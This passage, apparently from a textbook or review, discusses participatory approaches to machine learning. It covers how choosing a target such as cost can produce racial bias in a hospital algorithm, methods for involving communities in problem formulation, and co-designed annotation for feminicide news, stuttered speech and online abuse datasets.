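Here R is the risk score, Y is the outcome, and E[Y | R, Black] is the average outcome among Black patients with that score. The equation roughly holds if Y is cost, since at the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. It fails if Y is illness, since at the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

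The two results are compatible because the hospital spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will reproduce that gap even if, like this one, it does not use race as an input.

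To isolate the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| What the model predicts | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
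| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model does best at what it was built to predict, and the differences in performance are modest. But the Black share of the group nearly doubles between the first row and the last, which someone comparing the models only on accuracy would have little reason to notice.

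In a separate simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues measured the full gap in the original algorithm by replacing healthier White patients just above the program's threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%, far higher than with any of the three retrained models.

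Doctors' judgment did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among people with similar scores. Changing what the algorithm predicted helped much more. When the manufacturer tried predicting an index that combined cost and health, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84% in its national data.

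The choice of target can matter more than any later step. But the case is weaker evidence for participation, because researchers found the flaw by analyzing records and worked on the new target with the manufacturer. Patients might have spotted the problem sooner, since people who avoid doctors know that low spending doesn't mean good health. To use that knowledge, a project needs a way to get it from a conversation into a problem statement.

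### Drawing the causes together

Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues proposed one way to involve affected people in this decision in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020). System dynamics is a method for modeling how causes feed back on one another, which planners and engineers have used since the 1950s. In the community-based version, people who live with a problem build the model with trained facilitators.

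The inputs are a problem that people recognize, a group of residents and developers, and a facilitator. A typical exercise goes like this:

1. The group describes how the problem has changed over time, and lists the things that seem to affect it or follow from it.
2. Participants draw arrows from causes to effects. A plus sign means that the two move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions.
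3. They look for loops, where a chain of arrows returns to its starting point. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, is reinforcing, so a change feeds on itself. A loop with an odd number is balancing, so it pushes back against the change.
4. Where there is enough data, modelers can turn the diagram into a simulation and compare its behavior with what participants remember.
5. The group goes back to the original problem statement and asks whether it still makes sense.

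The hospital program makes a useful illustration, although nobody applied the method there. Developers working alone might draw this loop:

illness →(+) medical costs →(+) risk score →(+) extra help →(−) illness

It has one minus sign, so it is balancing. Illness raises costs, the score picks this up, and the extra help brings illness down. On this picture, cost is a sensible target. Patients might add another loop:

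trust in doctors →(+) visits →(+) medical costs →(+) risk score →(+) extra help →(+) trust in doctors

This loop has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing. Patients who distrust doctors visit less, cost less, score lower and get less help, which gives them no reason to trust doctors more. If both loops are real, the algorithm directs help to patients who already use the system rather than to those who stay away. The question could then change from "who will cost the most next year?" to "who is ill and not getting care?"

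The output is a diagram and a revised problem statement. The project team still has to choose a target variable, and that choice can go wrong too. Even chronic conditions, which seem a better target than cost, will make patients who never see a doctor look healthy, because a condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it. A good diagram would at least show this problem with an arrow from visits to diagnoses.

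A facilitator who suggests the first few variables can also steer the whole diagram. Participants know their own experience, but they may be wrong about which of two causes matters more, and a neat diagram can make a guess look like a finding. Developers can consult participants and then predict cost anyway. Martin and colleagues make a reasonable case that developers miss feedback loops when they work alone, but their paper proposes a method and does not show that projects using it end up with better targets.

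### Letting people's models vote

A causal diagram helps a group understand a problem, but it does not settle what to do when members want different things. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) addresses such disagreements. The project worked with a nonprofit whose volunteers collect surplus food from donors and drive it to organizations that feed people. Someone has to decide where each donation goes. A nearby pantry saves the volunteer a long drive, but a distant one may serve a poorer neighborhood.

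An engineer might have chosen to minimize driving time. Lee and colleagues instead made the target the participants' own judgments about who should receive a donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the nonprofit's staff all took part. In outline, the procedure was:

1. **Choose the factors.** Researchers and stakeholders settle what a decision should take into account, such as travel time, the poverty rate, and how long ago an organization last received food.
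2. **Build a model of each person.** Each participant compares pairs of possible recipients and says which should get the donation, and a program works out how much weight that person gives to each factor. Participants can also write scoring rules directly. They then look at how the models behave and choose the one that represents them better.
3. **Let the models vote.** When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings.
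4. **Hand over the result.** The nonprofit's staff see the highest-ranked organizations as recommendations.

The voting rule was the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. Here is an invented vote among five people's models:

| Model of | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
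| Volunteer 1 | Pantry | Kitchen | Shelter |
| Volunteer 2 | Pantry | Kitchen | Shelter |
| Recipient organization 1 | Shelter | Kitchen | Pantry |
| Recipient organization 2 | Shelter | Kitchen | Pantry |
| Staff member | Kitchen | Shelter | Pantry |

The kitchen gets 6 points, the shelter 5 and the pantry 4. Only one model ranked the kitchen first, but none ranked it last, so it wins as the compromise. If only first places had counted, the kitchen would have lost to the pantry and the shelter, which had two each.

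The result also depends on how much each group's votes count. If the volunteers' votes count three times because they do the driving, the pantry wins with 12 points to the kitchen's 10. Part of the argument about where the food should go therefore becomes an argument about how much each group's votes should count. People can debate that question in public more easily than they can debate a line of code, but it is no easier to answer.

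Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that the resulting algorithm distributed food better and seemed fairer to them. Building it also exposed inconsistencies in how the nonprofit's staff made decisions. These results are much better evidence than a proposal, but they come from one organization with a cooperative mission. Stakeholders who wanted to defeat one another might answer the comparisons strategically, and they could easily manipulate the Borda count by ranking a strong rival last.

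It also has weaknesses at earlier stages. A factor that nobody listed can't influence any model, however many people vote. People may judge a pair of invented recipients on a screen differently from a real delivery. The organizations that receive food may also have different interests from the people who eat it.

WeBuildAI keeps each person's view separate, much as disaggregated labels do, and combines the views only when it has to choose where a donation goes.

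### Who took part in Turin

Both methods assume that the project will produce some sort of algorithm, but a recent project in the Italian city of Turin began with a social problem and produced something else. *Co-Designing with Multiple Stakeholders and Datasets* (Annapureddy, Fornaroli and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers and the city administration tried to reduce "youth deviance", which ranged from antisocial behavior to crime. After a small meeting to decide whom to invite, 22 people attended a workshop. They were police officers, social workers, city officials, journalists and members of nongovernmental organizations (NGOs).

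Workshop participants complained that the city ran short projects where it needed continuous programs, and that politicians and people in the social sector were poorly connected. They suggested mediation by street educators, a permanent working group to talk to policymakers, and "neighborhood houses" in disused buildings. Annapureddy and colleagues say that the workshop produced no actionable recommendations. The researchers and the administration then settled on the narrower goal of supporting joint decisions based on evidence, and proposed a committee, a data dashboard and regular meetings.

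A second workshop revealed that some NGOs had no organized way of collecting data, so the project added a project manager, a data scientist and a sociologist to support the committee. Participants decided how often the committee should meet, and their feedback shaped the dashboard. At the first committee meeting, on youth deviance and drug abuse, an NGO representative proposed focusing on the misuse of psychotropic drugs inside and outside prison, and the members agreed. The committee can send a proposal to the city's councilors if two-thirds of its members approve.

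Nobody had to reduce "deviance" to a single score for each teenager, which was probably good. However, the participants had less influence over the basic framing than over the details. They suggested a permanent working group, but the dashboard is not on the published list of suggestions from the first workshop. The city also decided which organizations could formally take part and which data they could share.

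The most important group missing was the young people themselves. Annapureddy and colleagues acknowledge this, citing legal, ethical and procedural barriers. Those barriers may be real, but the effects of leaving young people out are visible in the data. The committee's members contributed records of school absence, a survey about aggression by young people, figures on young detainees, and some data on people whom NGOs serve. Teenagers might have asked for figures on what there is to do in the evening, or on how often the police stop them.

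All nineteen people who answered a survey after training, eleven of them police officers, valued the inclusive approach. The evaluation covered the design process but not its effects on young people, which Annapureddy and colleagues say would take years to assess.

### When participation comes too late

Turin shows why it is not enough to ask whether a project was participatory, since participatory projects can give people quite different amounts of power. In a 2023 review of the field, Delgado and colleagues distinguish projects that consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the result. People who are consulted might comment on a finished plan, while people who own a project would have the power to change its purpose.

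Most projects use weaker forms of participation, according to the evidence summarized in *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025). According to Delgado and colleagues, most participation happens after developers have made the core decisions. Corbett and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result using Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Most of the research they examined informed or consulted people rather than making them partners or giving them control.

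Recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or products a person sees, are a typical example. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) describe the usual process in *Recommending With, Not For*. Designers spot an opportunity, test their ideas on existing data, perhaps try them on a few users, and then release different versions to see which gets more clicks, viewing time or purchases. Users take part only by reacting to what the designers have made. When a person watches a video to the end and later regrets it, the viewing still counts in favor of showing similar videos, because the designers did not measure regret.

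In 2022, Sloane and colleagues made the sharpest version of this criticism, under the name "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and argue that projects often take people's labor or approval without giving them power in return. On this view, annotators already participate in most machine learning as workers. Birhane and colleagues argued the same year that the people a system affects most should be at the center of its development, although Elmqvist and colleagues find that the framework offers too few concrete methods.

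The objection about timing is strong, because once a hospital has decided to predict cost, patients who join to review the interface can only make the wrong answer easier to read. But if affected people are to share in choosing the target, they need to be involved every time it changes, not just at the start. At CarCorp, borrowers at the first meeting might happily have endorsed "better leads", but they would also have needed to be there months later, when a good lead became a credit score above 500. Similarly, researchers could detect the hospital algorithm's bias only after it had produced scores to compare with patients' health.

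The spread of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that one company trains and many others adapt, has further limited participation. Suresh and colleagues (2024) call this limit a "participatory ceiling" because people can influence how an organization uses such a model but have little control over the model itself. They suggest building layers between the general model and its uses, where people in a particular field could have more say. Elmqvist and colleagues accept much of this. Training a foundation model can cost over a billion dollars, which no community project can match, so they concentrate on the systems that people build on top of these models.

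That seems sensible for choosing what to predict. A clinic that adapts a general model to sort messages from patients still has to decide what counts as urgent. Patients can help with that decision, but they can't do much about what the model has already learned about illness. Large efforts also don't always need a large company. Elmqvist and colleagues point to a 2020 project in which Nekoto and colleagues built translation systems for more than 30 African languages, with contributors who had no formal training in the field.

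### Finding people and sharing decisions

Two lines of recent work try to answer the critics, the first of which is about finding participants. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined 37 participatory AI projects and interviewed five researchers who had run some. Researchers usually started the contact, most often through organizations, and mainly recruited people who would use the system or supply its data. Most participation took place during dataset building or after deployment, which fits the complaint that people arrive after the problem has been framed.

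The interviews help explain why. Community organizations need money for their staff's time, and funders are reluctant to pay for that time or for maintaining a system afterward. People may also distrust researchers because of what the same university previously did in their neighborhood. All five researchers relied heavily on personal networks, which made it easier to get a reply but harder to hear from anybody new. One left out a whole group of stakeholders because the approvals could have added years to the study, and regretted it.

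Kim and colleagues recommend building relationships before there is a project, for example by volunteering with local groups or attending their events. Communities could then bring their own problems to researchers, as happened in a few of the 37 projects. This advice suits somebody with a permanent job better than a doctoral student who needs to publish within a year or two. The evidence is also one-sided, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because they interviewed no community groups.

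A second line of work concerns what participants can decide once recruited. In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose a five-phase process, from framing to maintenance, with citizens as joint decision-makers in each phase. The framing phase should produce a shared definition of the problem, a first list of risks and a plan for participation. Communities would have a veto and share control of checkpoints throughout, so their influence would not depend only on what they said at the first meeting. The budget should cover costs such as childcare and travel.

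The proposal came out of a literature review and four three-hour workshops in Montréal with nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five civil-society advocates. This is an unusual group to decide what communities need, and nobody has yet shown that the full process works. Its main idea, a veto, is still an improvement on general appeals to listen, because anyone can check whether a veto exists.

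A veto also needs someone who can enforce it. Mushkani's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, looks to city governments for enforcement because they buy many of the systems that affect public space. A city could write contracts that require disclosure, give auditors access, and end the system's use on a set date unless the city renews it. Residents would then have some leverage over a supplier that has no other reason to answer them. This depends on the city being on the residents' side. That was not guaranteed in Turin, where the administration's support made the project possible but also set its limits.

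### The option of not building

The simplest use of a veto is to stop a project, and data scientists sometimes do this themselves. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who was building a model to flag patients at risk of celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. The model predicted test results well, but doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill to them, and the clinic meant to use the model on everyone who came in. The team could not find a way around this mismatch, so they dropped the project.

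CarCorp also stopped, because its models were inaccurate. Both projects would not have worked, but it is harder to stop a project that would work well and should not go ahead. Passi and Barocas discuss "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enroll. It might split a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four smaller ones for wealthy students, who then pay the rest of their tuition. By one estimate, this earns the university an extra $240,000 over four years. More accurate predictions would make the university better at diverting aid from the students who need it.

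Poor applicants would have good reason to veto that system, but wealthy applicants who receive a discount are also affected and would probably vote for it. Giving "the community" a veto therefore leaves open who belongs to the community and whether one group's refusal is enough.

Refusing to build a model also has drawbacks. In the hospital study, if the program had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2% of those enrolled would have been Black, compared with 19.2% in the program as it ran. A group that saw the cost-based algorithm and rejected prediction altogether would have given up that improvement. To choose well, people need to see more than one possible target before they vote, along with the option of having no model.

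Sometimes a partner can reject the model and still benefit from the project. One researcher told Kim and colleagues that a nonprofit had decided not to use the finished algorithm in its daily work, but that the research had taken care of important administrative tasks. In three of the five interviews, researchers said that algorithms they had built for nonprofits were no longer in use, often because the researchers had moved on or the organization had changed how it collected data. If a model is likely to fall out of use when its developers leave, the community may reasonably prefer to spend the time and money on something else.

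## Writing categories and guidelines with the people concerned

When a project goes ahead, a small research team usually turns its target into categories, writes guidelines for applying them, and hands the result to annotators. In co-designed annotation, people with direct experience of the subject help decide what the categories are, what each one covers and which examples go into the guidelines. They often do some of the labeling too.

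One reason to involve the people concerned is fairness, and another is that experience may count as expertise. People who live with something can notice things in the data that outsiders miss. For example, sighted crowdworkers labeled VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) reports that these workers were unsure what visual information a blind person would find useful. Better instructions might have helped, but someone who knew what information was useful would have had to write them.

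### Labeling news about murdered women

In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) set out to build a dataset of good and bad practices in news reports on gender-related violence, especially feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. A tool trained on it might one day warn an editor that a draft blames the victim. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, all with some expertise in gender-related issues or journalism. Many joined through a network that most of the researchers had built over five years with activists who record feminicides.

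The researchers couldn't simply adopt existing reporting guidelines, because these contradict one another. Some news organizations name the victim to honor her memory and remind readers that she was a person. Korean media usually withhold the name to protect her privacy and her family's. For Apache peoples and Aboriginal groups in Australia, naming the dead breaks a taboo. The category "Names the victim" would therefore not describe good practice everywhere.

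The work went through five stages:

1. **Draft.** The researchers wrote a list of practices in English, using published guidelines and earlier research, and translated it into Spanish and Portuguese.
2. **Label and discuss.** In December 2024, 50 people joined an online workshop. In rooms of five to ten, they each read one to three articles, labeled them with the draft list, and then compared their labels.
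3. **Revise.** The researchers went through the transcripts and comments. They added labels for images, and one for passive constructions that excuse the killer, which participants said were common in Spanish-language news.
4. **Separate the languages.** A Spanish workshop in May 2025 had 31 participants and an English one in July had 14. The rooms were smaller, with three to five people from the same country or region, and participants brought articles from home.
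5. **Label independently.** Of these participants, 28 went on labeling articles on their own, with a group chat and a weekly video meeting for questions.

The good practices on the list include saying plainly who committed the killing ("he killed his wife"), giving figures on earlier feminicides and printing a helpline number. The bad ones include blaming the victim and quoting a neighbor who calls the killer a good father. Annotators also rated each article from 1 to 7.

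At the first workshop, the English list gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, which was translated into Spanish as *crimen pasional*. That phrase has a history of excusing men who kill women, so Spanish-speaking annotators had an example of a different and more serious fault. A more careful translator might have avoided this mistake, but it is probably better not to translate examples at all. For *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023), which labeled online abuse in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, speakers of each language picked new examples that made the same point as the English ones.

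Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a killing. Gao and colleagues attributed this to different legal norms for documenting crimes, but a later discussion among Caribbean participants raised another reason. One participant said that locations help activists map where women are dying, but that when a report names a poor neighborhood, readers comment that everyone there is violent. One version of the labeling form lists "exact crime location" as an example of exposing irrelevant details about the victim, so anyone who follows that version would treat the location as irrelevant.

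### What participants changed

The discussions mattered most when they showed that a category was missing or too narrow. A group from Mexico read an article about the killing of a woman who worked as an escort. The article repeatedly mentioned her work, while it first called the man a "client" and later a "banker". As one participant put it, "His prestige grows as hers declines." The draft list barely covered how journalists describe perpetrators, so the group asked for labels that would.

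The Caribbean group read a Cuban report that a man had killed his former wife with "several machete blows" in a *batey*, a small and usually poor settlement. One participant had marked the phrase as sensationalism. Another pointed out that when a killing happens in a poor community, naming the weapon also gives readers an idea of what sort of people live there. The first agreed and added that the Chilean press covers killings by rich men in a far more dignified tone. The phrase therefore also counted as "othering", which means presenting a community as alien, and the first participant suggested that the definition of othering should cover such cases.

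A European group had mixed feelings about a trial report. The report's account of stalking and threats helped a researcher see a pattern of control, but its many paragraphs about the knife seemed unnecessary. The facilitator concluded that "sensationalism" covers the tone of the details and that the list needed another label for how much detail a report gives.

If these people had labeled alone and the researchers had taken a vote, the machete phrase might have been labeled "sensationalism" by two to one, and nobody would have learned that the definition of "othering" was too narrow. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the groups had an advantage other projects may lack. Everyone shared broadly feminist commitments, so they argued about how to describe bad reporting, not whether it was bad.

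### Bounding the context

At first, the researchers wanted one list of categories that would work everywhere, because developers usually train models on consistent labels. After the first workshop, they decided that this was impractical and would obscure real differences. Instead, they chose to "bound" the context, which means deciding what people need to have in common, such as a language, region or profession, before asking them to agree on categories.

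Within those bounds, the goal was a "tactical consensus", which Gao and colleagues define as a practical agreement that a group negotiates to meet a particular project's technical requirements. Participants have to accept the categories as useful for that project, but they do not have to believe that the categories are right everywhere or the best possible.

Grouping participants by language worked for the Spanish speakers, most of whom came from Latin America and shared much history and law. It worked badly for the English speakers, who lived in countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya and mostly spoke English as a second language. They had useful discussions about terms such as "honor killing" and "dowry death", but found it harder to develop shared categories from them. An Egyptian participant warned that English-language reports in the region are usually more progressive than Arabic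 ones, so a dataset of English reports would make the region's reporting look more progressive than it is.

Tactical consensus is a sensible answer to conceptual pluralism because it lets each context have its own definition without accepting every definition. But it leaves part of the decision to whoever draws the boundary around a context. Here the researchers drew it, and a boundary around journalists or victims' families would probably have produced a different list. Working in separate contexts also costs money, since each additional language means repeating most of the organizing. Gao and colleagues were still considering whether they could manage a Portuguese workshop.

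The payments show how hard it is to value this work. The first workshop was unpaid, partly because 113 people had registered. In later workshops, participants received $60 and room leaders $100. For independent labeling, everyone received $40, plus another $50 to $150 if they labeled at least five articles. The 28 annotators labeled between 1 and 60 articles each, with an average of 15.5, and completed about 430 forms in total. An annotator who labeled 60 articles therefore earned at most $190, or about $3.20 an article, while one who labeled a single article earned $40.

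The researchers chose this scale because they did not want to reward only volume, and participants' feedback was largely positive. They decided against asking participants how to set the pay because they thought budgets and payment systems left participants little to influence. That may be true, but pay is the decision in which participants' interests differ most clearly from the researchers'.

### Hearing a stutter

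Stuttering, which affects more than 1% of people, can involve repeating a sound or a word, stretching a sound (a prolongation), or getting stuck (a block). Speech-recognition software often leaves these events out of its transcripts, and can interrupt a speaker during a silent block. Developers need recordings with accurately marked stuttering to build better software.

The largest English collection, Sep-28k, contains more than 28,000 three-second clips from podcasts featuring people who stutter. Three annotators labeled each clip for five types of event. They had studied written descriptions and audio examples but were not clinicians. On a scale like Cohen's kappa, their agreement was 0.62 for word repetitions and 0.57 for interjections such as "um", but only 0.40 for sound repetitions, 0.25 for blocks and 0.11 for prolongations.

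In 2025, Charan Sridhar and Shaomei Wu, two researchers who stutter, published new labels for 2,621 of the clips. They favored clips on which the original annotators had been unanimous, yet still changed the labels of more than a quarter. Tang and colleagues, who include Wu, compared the new labels with the majority vote of the original annotators:

| Event | Clips marked only by the original annotators | Clips marked only in the new labels |
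|---|---|---|
| Prolongation | 288 | 35 |
| Block | 251 | 67 |
| Interjection | 193 | 85 |
| Sound repetition | 119 | 110 |
| Word repetition | 88 | 55 |

If the differences were mostly slips, the two columns should be about equal, as they are for sound repetitions. But for prolongations, events that only the original annotators marked are eight times as common as events that only the new labels include. The original annotators seem to have counted a broader range of sounds as prolongations.

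Sep-28k defined a prolongation as an elongated syllable and an interjection as a filler word. People who don't stutter also say "ummmm" while they think, and an annotator who marked that sound was following the instructions. Sridhar objected that the annotators had "followed a rigid playbook" instead of asking whether the speaker was stuttering. Tang and colleagues treat the extra marks as false positives, which is reasonable if the purpose is to detect stuttering. But much of the disagreement may be about what the label means, so it may be unfair to blame the annotators' hearing.

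The three-second clips also made their job harder. In a clip that short, it can be impossible to tell "um" from "I'm", or whether a pause comes from a block or from somebody thinking.

The new labels also have weaknesses. Each clip has only one set, so it is impossible to calculate how far other people who stutter would agree with it. Wu helped produce the new labels and was the senior author of the study that compared them, so the comparison isn't independent. It is good evidence that an experienced listener hears these clips differently, but weaker evidence that the new labels are correct.

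### Guidelines in three phases

Tang and colleagues then wrote new guidelines with eight participants, seven of whom stutter. In the first phase, from March to June 2025, Tang, who does not stutter, listened to clips with conflicting labels and noted possible reasons for the conflicts. The team also interviewed Sridhar and Rong Gong, an AI professional who stutters and had helped build a Mandarin dataset of stuttered speech. Both described cues that rules would probably miss, such as strain in the voice, a change in breathing, or a word that seems to replace one the speaker was avoiding.

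The second phase, in June and July, tested a draft of the guidelines. Sridhar joined three sessions and Gong one. They labeled a five-minute recording, compared the results with the researchers' and revised the draft before the next session. Then two clinicians who specialize in stuttering, one of whom stutters, labeled another fifteen minutes of speech and discussed where their labels differed. The participants kept Sep-28k's five types of event, which they thought detailed enough to be useful without creating too much work.

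In the third phase, four people who had contributed recordings reviewed how different annotators had labeled them. Tang and colleagues asked them to imagine several uses, including video captions, voice commands and therapy. Their preferences depended on the use. For a smart speaker, they mostly wanted the software to get the content right, but in other settings they wanted their stutter transcribed. One speaker, Tatianna, had a job interview where people mistook the stuttering for incompetence, and wished there had been an accurate record of it.

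The notation lets one transcript serve both purposes. Annotators write repeated sounds, repeated words and stuttered fillers in square brackets, and mark each event with a slash and a letter. To get a verbatim transcript, a program removes the marks and the brackets but keeps the words inside them. To get a cleaned transcript, it removes the bracketed words too:

| What the speaker does | Annotated transcript | Verbatim | Cleaned |
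|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "pr" three times | `[pr-pr-pr-]/sprepare` | pr-pr-pr-prepare | prepare |
| Says "my" two extra times | `[my my]/r my name` | my my my name | my name |
| Says "uh" as part of a stutter | `I [uh]/i work` | I uh work | I work |
| Blocks before "name" | `My /bname` | My name | My name |
| Stretches the first "m" | `M/pommy` | Mommy | Mommy |

The last two rows show a limit of the scheme. Blocks and prolongations add no letters, so both plain versions omit them and only the marks record them. The cleaned version also keeps an ordinary "um", because annotators bracket fillers only when they are part of a stutter, so they have to decide why someone said "um" before transcribing it.

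According to the guidelines, air flows continuously during a prolongation but comes in bursts during a block, and a rush of breath before a word can reveal a block too short to hear as a pause. Annotators should also look at the sound wave, because one popular labeling program starts from automatic segments that can leave out a quiet block. The clinicians warned against turning these tips into fixed rules, so the guidelines present them as things to consider.

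### Where people who stutter disagreed

Lived experience did not produce agreement on labels. In one recording, a speaker seemed to say "how", stretch an "h" and then say "how" again. One set of labels included a repetition and a prolongation, but Sridhar heard a single block. He explained that stretching a sound is like slowly pushing open a heavy door, while this speaker was bumping into a jammed one again and again. Someone who had never stuttered would be unlikely to think of this explanation.

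Sridhar also heard a light block among repeated sounds where Wu, who stutters too, heard only the repetitions. They replayed the segment and still disagreed. The two clinicians wrote down a stuttered "hackathon" differently, one as a long run of repetitions and the other as repetitions with a prolongation in the middle. On "working", one heard a prolongation and the other heard nothing unusual.

Some disputes were about what counts as stuttering. The clinician who stutters did not want to rely much on breathing, since people often use it to *avoid* a block. Wu asked whether hiding a stutter with a breathing technique isn't still stuttering. The clinician called that "the one-million-dollar question" and did not settle it.

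Tatianna, one of the speakers, said that one set of labels correctly described repetitions in the sound, but that what had happened was a block, because Tatianna's blocks come out as repetitions. Two other speakers found small events in their own speech that both annotators had missed. Tang and colleagues want to respect the speaker's authority, which seems right when the question is what the speaker went through. But a model receives only the audio. If two moments sound identical and differ only in how they felt, it can't learn to separate them, and labels based on the feeling will look like noise. Labeling the sound may be better for captions, while the speaker's account may matter more for therapy.

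The team settled some cases by convention. When annotators can't tell whether a short word such as "add" contains a repeated sound or is itself repeated, they mark a repeated word. For the rest, Wu proposed replacing the majority vote with a chain of review, in which one person labels a recording and others with relevant experience check it in turn. One of the clinicians and one of the speakers have since taken on reviewing all the annotations. This should catch more missed blocks than a vote would, but a reviewer who changes a label erases the earlier one unless the project saves every version. One speaker, Adedotun, suggested marks such as `/b::/p` for events that could be a block or a prolongation, which would at least record the doubt.

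### Definitions that changed during labeling

Neither project could have written its final categories in advance, because people noticed the gaps only when they tried to label real examples. The same thing happened in two earlier projects on abuse and vandalism.

Arora and colleagues built the Uli dataset for a browser tool that hides abusive posts from the person who installs it. They first interviewed more than thirty activists and researchers, who did not mind if the tool hid too much, since nobody else would lose access to the posts. That justified a broader definition of abuse than a platform might use. Four researchers then spent three months testing and simplifying the categories before a larger group of activists and researchers labeled Twitter posts. All the annotators identified as women or as LGBTQIA+.

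To learn the guidelines, pairs of annotators labeled a hundred posts and discussed their differences, and repeated the exercise two or three times. Some had misread the instructions, but others were imagining different targets. The posts did not show whom they addressed, so each annotator had made up a context. "You're too stupid to be on television", to take an invented case, is a plain insult if the target is a man, but many of the annotators would call it gendered abuse if the target is a woman. Arora and colleagues therefore split the question in two:

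- Would this be gendered abuse if it were *not* aimed at someone of a marginalized gender?
- Would it be gendered abuse if it were?

On 6,058 of the roughly 23,000 posts, at least one annotator answered the two questions differently. With the original question, those answers would have depended on whom the annotator had in mind. Annotators still disagreed with each other after the split. Agreement on the two questions ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 across the three languages, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle many annotators and missing labels.

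Categories also need careful documentation. The Uli paper's list of final tasks seems to swap the explanations of the two questions, and *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Arora and Prabhakar, 2024) numbers the questions in the opposite order. Anyone who trains a model on the data should check which question each column refers to.

On Wikipedia, participants rewrote a definition themselves. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets editors choose edits, label them as damaging or not, and debate the labels on ordinary discussion pages. In a field study, 12 editors labeled 757 edits and could receive up to $150 each. Early on, two of them gave opposite labels to an edit that added links to a paragraph already full of them. One thought the added links made the article harder to read, and the other thought they did no real damage.

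The researchers had defined a damaging edit only as one that "causes damage to the article". After a discussion, the participants decided that an edit is constructive if it improves the article, and "not damaging" if it makes the article neither better nor worse. They also excluded edits that only administrators could still see, and added a warning that the dataset does not represent Wikipedia as a whole.

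Each edit has a main label that anyone can change but that should reflect consensus, and the system keeps everyone's individual label and stated confidence beside it. A project can therefore use a single label and still see who disagreed. However, one participant worried that less experienced editors might follow the "big guys" in open discussion, and the individual labels don't show whether someone changed theirs out of deference or after hearing a better argument.

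### Who takes part, and at what cost

These groups were small. Eight people helped write the stuttering guidelines, sixteen annotators stayed with Uli to the end, and twelve people took part in the Wikipedia study. Size matters less for writing categories than for estimating what a population thinks, since a single person can point out that a label is missing. But people who volunteer tend to care about the subject and share views. Tang and colleagues say their participants were probably better off and more at ease with technology than most people who stutter. Several were also active in organizations that promote acceptance of stuttering, and people who mainly want therapy to make them more fluent might have chosen different labels.

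The work can also be distressing. Gao and colleagues asked people to read many accounts of murdered women, and ended the first workshop with a moment of mourning and a breathing exercise. They let participants choose how much to do, and about 60% of those in the later workshops went on to label articles alone. People who stutter may find it painful to hear recordings of themselves, so Tang and colleagues asked for explicit consent before playing any. Uli's annotators could skip a question or leave at any time, and four of the original twenty left. Relying on lived experience often means asking people about the experiences they would least like to repeat, which makes participation-washing a particular risk when pay is low or participants cannot change anything.

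Recognition can be part of the return. Uli's annotators are co-authors of the paper, apart from one who asked to remain anonymous. That exception points to a danger that Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, discuss for recordings of queer speakers. A gender label may seem harmless to most people, but it can reveal that a nonbinary speaker belongs to a group that others target. Their proposed framework has four overlapping phases:

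- **Community:** whom the project serves and whom it leaves out.
- **Project formulation:** what speech to collect, who may use it and how to store it.
- **Modes of participation:** how people contribute and receive credit.
- **Personal autonomy:** which choices belong to the group and which to each speaker.

The last phase is the most useful addition, because a group can reasonably agree on what sort of speech to collect, but a majority should not decide to put a particular person's voice online. Sheppard and colleagues also suggest letting speakers withdraw their data, though this is harder once a dataset has been copied or used for training. Nobody has yet built a dataset with the framework, so its value in practice is unknown.

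### Do the labels make better models?

There is little evidence so far. Gao and colleagues report no agreement scores, and their experiments with models were still under way. Tang and colleagues report neither agreement scores for the new guidelines nor a model trained on the new annotations.

Two other projects did train models on labels from affected people. In *TIDEs*, Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025) worked with four trans and nonbinary annotators, who labeled social media posts for transphobia and discussed them to reach consensus. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.81. They note that Perspective, a widely used commercial filter for toxic language, does only slightly better than chance on one subtle form of transphobia, which suggests that a specialized dataset was worth building. But Perspective's developers did not design it for that task, so the comparison can't show whether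 it mattered who labeled the posts.

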